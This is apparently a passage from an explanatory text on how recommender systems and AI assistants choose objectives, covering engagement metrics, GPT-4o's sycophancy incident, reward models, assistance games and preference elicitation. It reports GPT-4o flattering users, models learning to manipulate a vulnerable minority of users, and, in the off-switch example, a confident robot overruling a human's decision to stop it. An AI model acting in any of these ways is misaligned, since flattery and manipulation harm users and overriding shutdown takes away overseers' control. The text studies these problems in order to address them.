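In the 2026 interview, Beaupré said that YouTube aims at long-term value to the user and that no single metric indicates it well. The weight of each signal varies between people and devices. For example, time spent may be more informative on a television, and a "like" more informative on a phone, where giving one takes less effort. PPC Land points out that he gave no data to support his claims, so outsiders can't check how much weight YouTube gives satisfaction when it conflicts with watch time. It also reports that in June 2026 YouTube replaced the dislike button on its short videos with a heart, which changed one of the signals.

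### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

Facebook tried to measure something more ambitious than satisfaction. In January 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and he expected time on Facebook to fall. Later that month, another Fortune (2018) report said it had fallen by roughly 5% after changes to the feed.

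Facebook also had a commercial reason for the new objective. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), which draws on internal documents reviewed by the Wall Street Journal, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave. The new objective was supposed to both improve well-being and reverse this decline, so staff had to decide what to do if the two aims conflicted.

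Facebook used points to measure how meaningful an interaction was. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or message 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. To help set the weights, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful, according to the news station KEYT. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

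But a comment can be an insult. Before any multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes and 2 friendly comments scores 100 + 60 = 160 points, while a provocative post with 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 20 hostile comments scores 10 + 50 + 600 = 660. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this effect. Its post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed struggled to reach people with its posts about animals and self-care.

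Peretti was not a neutral source, because his business depended on Facebook traffic, but Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion. They found that false and toxic material was especially common among reshared posts, and their surveys in the summer of 2018 found many users who thought their feeds had got worse. Posters also adapted to the new ranking, and one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative as a result. The change did have benefits, since users found posts from close friends more meaningful and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. A company spokesman argued that a ranking change could not be the source of the world's divisions, many of which were older than Facebook.

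Staff proposed several corrections. One removed a boost for posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed from user to user. Facebook adopted this for civic and health content in spring 2020, and tests showed that it reduced the spread of false posts. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", even though that metric was only a proxy and the tests were evidence about the goal it was supposed to serve.

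Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material. When the company eventually cut the reaction's weight in its ranking to zero, users saw less misinformation and violent content and were as active as before. Lowering a post's score afterwards was less reliable. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half that score was still enough to put them at the top of a feed.

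From 2021, Facebook gave comments and shares less weight for political posts and relied more on surveys. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, a company post with later updates, report that people in the company's tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable. The company applied the change worldwide in July 2022. But Social Media Today, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that demoting political content reduced views of high-quality news publishers more than views of less trusted ones, and that complaints about misinformation rose. The company revised its approach to political content again in January 2025, and users who want to see less of it can now turn off a default setting.

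### The audit of Twitter's ranking

A feed full of angry posts may reflect the user's own choices, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking. To separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of those choices, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two versions of the same person's Twitter feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025).

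In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order. They judged the emotions each tweet expressed, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see more like it. For political tweets, they also reported how they now felt about each side.

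The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of Twitter's ranking compared with showing the newest tweets first. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or their own side, depending on the author | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
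| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. Yet users rated the tweets it chose only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and rated its political tweets lower. For political content, then, users' behavior conflicted with their stated preferences.

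Milli and colleagues next built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, choosing the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The new feed did no better than Twitter's at improving readers' feelings about their opponents. People may sincerely prefer to hear only from those who agree with them, so a feed that follows their stated wishes can still be bad for public debate.

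In another variant, when a person had rated two tweets equally, the researchers chose the less hostile one. Hostility then fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. This suggests that a platform could serve a social aim while departing little from users' stated wishes, at least where people are indifferent between posts.

The audit has several limits. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of them already chosen for engagement, whereas a real platform might have found polite tweets from the other side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The comparison may also understate the ranking's influence, because people often follow accounts the algorithm first showed them.

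### What happens when researchers change the feed

The audit measured how people felt just after reading a tweet, so it could not show whether those feelings last. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the effect of the platforms' ranking algorithms for up to three months. Their 2023 results showed no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents. But the experiment changed only some users' feeds, so it could not show whether the ranking encourages politicians and publishers to write angrier posts, as the Polish party said it did.

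In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. They used a browser extension, so they did not need X's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic actions, and the extension moved them up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made people's feelings towards the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The experiment was too short to show whether these effects would last.

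In an experiment reported in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some current issues. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, and neither switch significantly changed people's feelings about the opposing party. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If so, a test that turns off a ranking algorithm may show no effect because the algorithm has already changed whom people follow.

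These experiments make it unlikely that replacing engagement ranking with a chronological feed would reduce political hostility much within a few months. Showing users fewer hostile posts looks more promising, but someone has to decide which posts count as hostile, and that can't be determined from users' clicks.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Chatbot developers can ask users whether they liked an answer. That avoids some of the guesswork of interpreting behaviour, but approval is still a proxy for what people want. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

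OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also suspected that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

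OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers can show how a useful signal may do harm. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has a weight of 20%, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The ranking reverses at a weight of one third, so developers who raised the weight gradually might see nothing wrong until they passed that point.

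OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions, and people seemed to like the new model. That test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery could be expected to pass it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the results of the evaluations and the A/B test.

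By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over poor behaviour even if the A/B results were good.

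Research suggests that other developers who optimise for approval will face the same problem. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues had already trained language models on feedback from simulated users in 2024. Even when only 2% of the users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them. The models behaved normally with everyone else, so the harm would barely show up in an average over all users.

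In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction may therefore not be enough, because people may remain satisfied with advice that harms them. Measuring the harm would require evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether the user and the other person made up.

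### The platforms' reply

Platforms have a serious case for continuing to use engagement. Surveys reach few people, and those who answer may not be typical. Survey questions also cover one video or post at a time, while the platform has to rank thousands in a fraction of a second. And if people disliked a feed, they could stop using it.

Facebook's internal evidence gives this argument some support. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a 2018 presentation by an employee who called the evidence in favour of ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". People preferred ranked feeds to chronological ones, and use dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off. But the employee also thought ranking had made friendship on Facebook less meaningful. When the software hides posts that don't interest us, adding a friend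 has almost no downside, and people share less about their own lives.

In the two-system model, the option to leave protects users only weakly. The user in the earlier example keeps visiting until her benefit falls to zero, so a platform could take away nearly all of that benefit without losing her. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy afterwards, and some were happier. People might return because their friends are there, even if they would prefer a different feed.

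Developers can use a small number of survey answers to learn which behaviour goes with satisfaction, then rely on that behaviour for everyone else. YouTube's and Facebook's predicted ratings both do this. In a 2020 update to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*, Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019) explain that Facebook was combining surveys with actions such as hiding or reporting a post to predict what people would not want to see. Other researchers look at whether users come back. In the two-system model, system 2 decides whether to visit, so a return visit is better evidence of the user's considered preference than an extra half hour on the platform. People can also return out of habit, so developers need to check this measure against what users say too.

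### Courts and regulators in 2026

Some regulators have begun to treat designs that prolong use as a possible harm in themselves. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these might harm users, including children. TikTok rejected the finding.

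In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, negligent in the design of their platforms. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to them as a child. Both companies disputed the verdict. The jury decided whether the companies were liable to one person, so its verdict can't show how the same design affects most users.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests that a general ban on features such as autoplay would block helpful uses along with harmful ones. Autoplay does the most harm when videos are hard to stop watching and of little value, but it may be convenient for someone following a lecture course. A regulator could ask a platform to find out which situation its users are in by adding a pause after each video for a random sample of them. In the earlier example, users of both sites watched eight videos. If the pause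 gave system 2 a chance to decide, viewing would fall to five videos on the site that relied on hooking people and stay at eight on the other. Real users might also leave because the pauses annoyed them, so the platform would need to ask some of them whether they were glad to have stopped.

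## Systems that infer the objective from people

A platform that pauses its videos to find out whether viewers want to continue is using behaviour as evidence about a goal. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that AI systems in general should work this way. A machine's only objective would be to satisfy human preferences, and it would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. A machine that only maximises a written objective has no reason to check whether the objective is right.

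### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats writing a reward function as another kind of behaviour, so the reward a designer writes is evidence of what she wants. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on her test maps, which contain grass and dirt. Later the robot comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight into it.

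The method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that led to good behaviour on her training maps. Let w* be the weights she really gives to each feature of a route, such as its length or the amount of grass, and let w̃ be the weights she wrote down. Let φ̃ be the average features of the routes that the robot takes in training when it follows w̃. The true value of those routes is w*·φ̃, and the probability that Alice writes w̃ is

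P(w̃ | w*) = exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

Here β reflects how good she is at writing rewards. Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written, so that the probabilities sum to one. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes we know which reward functions Alice could have written and how the robot would behave under each.

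Suppose Alice could write either a reward that penalises grass or one that ignores it. On the training map, the reward with the penalty sends the robot over six squares of dirt, and the other sends it over four squares of grass. Each square subtracts 1 point for time. If Alice dislikes grass, each grass square subtracts another point, so the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8. With β = 1, she would then write the grass penalty with probability e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 88%. If she doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is 12%. If the two possibilities were equally likely at first, the fact that she wrote the penalty makes it 88% likely that she dislikes grass.

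The robot learns nothing about lava, because the training map had none. Alice would have been equally likely to write this reward whether or not she minded lava. If the robot started with a 50% probability that each square of lava subtracts an extra 6 points, the probability is still 50%.

Now the robot must choose between eight squares of dirt and a four-square route that crosses one square of lava. The dirt route is worth −8. The short route is worth −4 if lava is harmless and −10 if it isn't, which averages −7, so a robot that maximises the average will cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a cautious planner, which judges each route by its worst value under a sample of the rewards that remain plausible. This robot takes the dirt route, because −8 is better than −10.

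In their simulations, lava covered 5% of the test maps, and the cautious robot entered it much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

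The cautious planner also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a square holding a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could use its remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### Assistance games

A year earlier, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had described the interaction between a human and a robot as a two-player game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. In each round, both players see the state of the world, s, and choose actions, aᴴ and aᴿ. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it observes the human's actions.

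A robot can share a person's reward without copying her desires. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to help her get coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

Both players gain if the robot understands the goal, so the human has a reason to teach it. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and that θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

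| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The robot in this table assumes that she makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment. She can give up 0.02 points to correct its estimate of what she values, and gain 4.1. People who understand how a robot learns will therefore often act differently than they would alone.

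A robot can be wrong in either direction about whether someone is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game with a shared reward, a robot that takes a teacher's actions at face value does better than one that looks for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a user tells an assistant to book a table "for Friday", and there is an 80% chance that she means this Friday and a 20% chance that she means next Friday. The right booking is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one −20. Booking this Friday without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 points on average. If the assistant asks first and she answers correctly, she gets 10 − c points, where c is the number of points she loses by being asked. Asking is therefore better if c is less than 6.

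In general, let p be the probability of the likelier meaning, G the value of the right action and L the value of the wrong one. The assistant should ask if

c < (1 − p)(G − L).

At p = 99%, asking a question is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.3 points. The stakes matter as much as the uncertainty. If the user could fix a wrong booking at a loss of 1 point, L would be 9, and even at p = 80% asking would be worthwhile only if it lost less than 0.2 points.

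*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to language-model assistants. In its method, REVOIR, a language model proposes several possible intentions behind a request and scores how well each fits the conversation. The program then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the result. The assistant asks the best question only if its estimated value, minus a penalty for asking, is greater than the value of acting immediately.

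One test of REVOIR used household tasks, such as making an omelette for a user with unstated preferences like non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct a wrong answer, consistent with the formula. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they had more time to think, and seemed to use that time to improve the answer to whatever they assumed the user meant.

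All the users in these tests were language models, and real people may give vaguer answers or get annoyed. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only when combined with another.

A machine that is uncertain about its objective might let people switch it off, as Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues argued in 2017. Say a robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while stopping it is worth 0. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, but leaving the decision to a person who knows which it is would be worth 6. If the robot instead puts the chance of a good plan at 95% and the person misjudges one plan in five, going ahead is worth 9 and leaving it to her only 7.5, so the robot would overrule her. Overruling her is reasonable if the 95% is well founded, but dangerous if it comes from a mistake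 in the robot's model.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The most widely used way of learning an objective from people is simpler than an assistance game. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They assume that each answer has a score, r, and that the chance of a judge choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

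P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this formula in 1952. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. In the other direction, if 75 of 100 judges choose A, its lead is ln(75/25), or about 1.1. (Alice's choice between two rewards followed the same formula, with a difference of 2.)

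The reward model is a neural network that computes r from the text of the prompt and the answer, so developers don't need 100 judges for each pair. Training adjusts its parameters to minimise the sum of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) over all the comparisons, which makes the judges' choices as probable as possible. The model can then score answers that no judge has seen. Only differences between scores are meaningful, since adding 5 points to every answer's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

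The Bradley-Terry formula treats human errors as random slips that become rarer as the difference in quality grows. It doesn't account for errors that judges share. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, the reward model will learn to score the longer answer one point higher, and more comparisons will only make that estimate more precise. The formula also can't distinguish judges who are all unsure from two groups who firmly disagree, which matters for anyone trying to combine their views fairly.

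Many developers now let another language model make the comparisons. This costs less, but Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that the reward then inherits the judging model's biases and blind spots.

Developers usually then treat the fitted score as the objective and discard the uncertainty about it, which makes it possible to overoptimise the reward model. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that training an assistant to give highly rated single answers also discourages it from asking questions. A clarifying question may lead to a much better answer two messages later, but a judge who sees only one message can't give the question credit for that.

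### Separating goals from mistakes

All these methods need a model of how people's actions depend on what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a game where a person and a robot build a shape from blocks. It points out that what the robot can learn from an action depends on the person's whole policy. If she would have put the first block in the same place whatever shape she wanted, the robot learns nothing about the shape from seeing her put it there.

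Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't reveal how a person's goals lead to their actions. They describe a person as a decision procedure, p, that turns a reward, R, into a policy, π, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees at most π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose the Go champion Lee Sedol wins most of his games and loses a few. He may want to win and occasionally blunder. Or he may want to lose, but be so bad at it that he usually wins. He may even want nothing, and just play the moves he plays. All three explanations can predict the same moves, so watching more games won't show which is right.

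Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, so choosing the simplest one may not rule them out. A realistic account of Lee has to describe both his goals and his particular weaknesses, while "he wants whatever he does" needs only a description of his moves.

This result rules out learning preferences from behaviour without any assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the right assumptions would solve the problem, and people understand each other by making them. For example, we assume that professional players usually want to win. Russell has used Lee to argue that a program shouldn't infer a wish to lose from a losing move. The assumptions can also be rough. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot learned most from a person's demonstrations when it expected her to be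 fairly rational. When it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and when it expected perfect behaviour, it couldn't distinguish between the many goals that led to the same route.

Developers can also study the mistakes people make when the goal is known, then use what they learn to infer goals in other situations. The largest test of an assistance game so far used this approach.

### Building houses in Minecraft

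Laidlaw and colleagues had an assistant help people build houses in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the player can see the blueprint of the house, so the assistant has to work it out from what the player does. Both gain a point for a correct block and lose a point for a wrong one. The space holds 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

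A standard reinforcement learning algorithm hardly helped. Its early guesses about where to put blocks were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, it did slightly better, but they warned that this reward might encourage an assistant to stop the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

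AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, then uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions.

To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated player. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of human play. Two of the models assumed that people act almost optimally, and these finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these two models did worst when paired with the other simulated players. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning. It finished 26% of a house.

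The table compares assistants working with this simulated player.

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the player |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Trained to predict a player's next action | 2.3% | 240 |
| Then also trained to imitate an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The researchers then tested the assistants with 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human helper, in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the player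 removed one of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest.

This is good evidence that an assistance game can work with a huge number of possible goals. But the researchers gave every player an exact blueprint, which let them separate people's goals from their mistakes, and no such blueprint exists for what a patient or a voter wants. The study also didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human ratings, because the researchers thought people would struggle to judge single moves in the game. They left using assistance games to train language models for future work.

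*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games in which the person's preference may change between rounds. It presents efficient algorithms that eventually earn, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Particular games may be much easier than the worst case. However, the guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which few people will do.

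### A goal missing from the list

A system can infer a person's goal only if its set of possible goals includes it. Suppose a navigation system assumes that a driver wants either the fastest route or the cheapest one, but she actually likes scenic roads. Scenic roads happen to have few tolls, so each trip is twice as likely under "cheapest" as under "fastest". After ten trips, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of "cheapest". The system is now almost certain of something false, so it stops asking questions. With the same stakes as in the restaurant booking, a question would be worth asking only if the penalty for asking were less than about 0.03.

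The methods that plan for the worst case have the same weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they can't expect inverse reward design to work well unless its candidate rewards include a reasonable approximation to the true one. Liu and colleagues' robust training method guarantees an improvement only if the true reward is among its candidates. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that such errors can also remove a robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

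One defence is to check whether any of the hypotheses explains the person's behaviour well. Andreea Bobu and colleagues showed in 2020 how a robot can estimate how well its hypotheses fit and learn less from a person's corrections when none does. For example, the navigation system might detect that the driver often passes up roads that are both faster and cheaper. Another defence is to use a language model to suggest goals, as REVOIR does. The model could propose "she likes the view" even if no programmer had listed that goal, although it might still miss an unusual one.

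### Are preferences the right thing to infer?

Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that even a perfect estimate of someone's preferences would be the wrong target, because preferences leave out the reasons behind them. Some values may also be impossible to compare, in which case no single reward function could represent them all. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects could agree on. For example, a tutoring program might correctly infer that a student wants the answers to his homework, but a good tutor wouldn't just give him the answers.

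Defenders of assistance games can answer that θ doesn't have to be a preference. Laidlaw and colleagues let it stand for any information that defines the shared goal, such as a set of tests that a computer program should pass, so it could also describe what a good tutor does. The mathematics would still apply, but developers would need different evidence. They would have to consult teachers and parents to learn the standards for tutoring, because watching the student would not be enough.

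The objection is also compatible with inferring what people mean, and with REVOIR, which Zhi-Xuan co-wrote. An assistant can work out what a user intends by a request while the standards of its role limit how it responds.

A harder problem for assistance games is that people's goals can change in response to the assistant. In the 2016 version, θ stays fixed throughout the game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it change, but their guarantee requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, and they prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences can depend on earlier rounds. As Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments with bets suggested, people sometimes form a preference only when asked for one, and then the assistant has no settled θ to discover.

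## Asking stakeholders what the system should aim for

Software that decides which charity gets donated groceries affects the shop that gives them, the volunteer who drives them and the families who eat them. These stakeholders may want different things from the software, whereas an assistant that helps one player build a house has only one person to learn from. Developers can ask stakeholders what they want instead of inferring it from their behavior.

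Developers who ask stakeholders what a system should aim for have to decide whom to ask, how to find out what they think (elicitation), and how to combine their answers when they differ (aggregation). Each choice can change the result. If a city asks only drivers about parking, it won't learn what cyclists want, whichever voting rule it uses. Different traditions focus on different steps. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) describes both social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, and value-sensitive design, which starts from the ethical values of everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly. Critics of value-sensitive design object that considering everyone affected makes the task unmanageably large.

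### Finding one person's trade-off weight

Elicitation is easiest to study with one person, because there are no differing preferences to combine. Suppose a doctor wants a model to decide which patients to test for cancer. She would accept some false alarms to avoid missing a case, but may be unable to say how many. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, call the task of finding this out metric elicitation. In their method, the doctor says which of two classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) she prefers, because people are often inaccurate when they rate a classifier on an absolute scale.

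In the simplest version, the value of a classifier to the doctor is

m₁ × TP + m₀ × TN,

where TP is the share of patients it correctly flags and TN the share it correctly clears. The best classifier then flags everyone whose risk of cancer is at least m₀/(m₁ + m₀). If a missed cancer is as bad as nine false alarms, m₁ is nine times m₀ and the threshold is 10%. Each trade-off weight has its own threshold, so a method that finds her preferred threshold has also found the weight.

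Suppose 1,000 patients have risks spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the doctor gives a missed cancer nine times the weight of a false alarm, though she doesn't know this number. We assume only that she thinks a missed cancer is at least as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is between 0 and 50%. Because the risks are evenly spread, she prefers whichever of two classifiers has a threshold closer to her own.

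| Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | She prefers | A missed cancer is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 missed, 500 false alarms | 125 missed, 125 false alarms | 1 | more than 3 false alarms |
| 0 missed, 500 false alarms | 31 missed, 281 false alarms | 1 | more than 7 |
| 0 missed, 500 false alarms | 8 missed, 383 false alarms | 2 | 7 to 15 |
| 2 missed, 440 false alarms | 8 missed, 383 false alarms | 2 | 7 to 9.7 |

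This is a binary search, in which each answer halves the range of possible thresholds. Hiranandani and colleagues don't assume that risks are evenly spread, so their algorithm may need four comparisons for each halving. The number of comparisons still grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate. Their algorithm also tolerates some wrong answers.

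The doctor is most likely to answer wrongly near the end. By her own standard, the two classifiers in the last row are about as bad as 457 and 453 false alarms, so she could easily pick the worse one. The figures in the first row are 500 and 1,250, so she would probably get that one right.

The method assumes that the doctor cares only about how many errors of each type the model makes. If she thinks missing cancer is worse in a 30-year-old than in a 90-year-old, these questions won't reveal it. They also won't reveal the views of her patients, who undergo the biopsies. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) points out that companies often compare classifiers in pairs too. In an A/B test, the whole population of users takes the doctor's place, but a population may not have a single trade-off weight.

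### Why the voting rule matters

Suppose five people have to choose between plans A, B and C. Three of them rank the plans A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority puts A first, so A wins an ordinary vote.

The Borda rule gives a plan 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for a third. A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and C gets 2, so B wins instead of A, the winner of the ordinary vote. Both counts are correct, but A gives three people their favourite and the other two their last choice, while B gives everyone their first or second choice.

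In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids all such difficulties. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, and asked for three things:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

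With three or more options, no rule satisfies all of these. The Borda rule fails the second requirement. If plan C is withdrawn, A gets 3 points and B gets 2, so A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Majority votes on each pair of plans satisfy all three requirements but may not produce a consistent ranking. If one person ranks the plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

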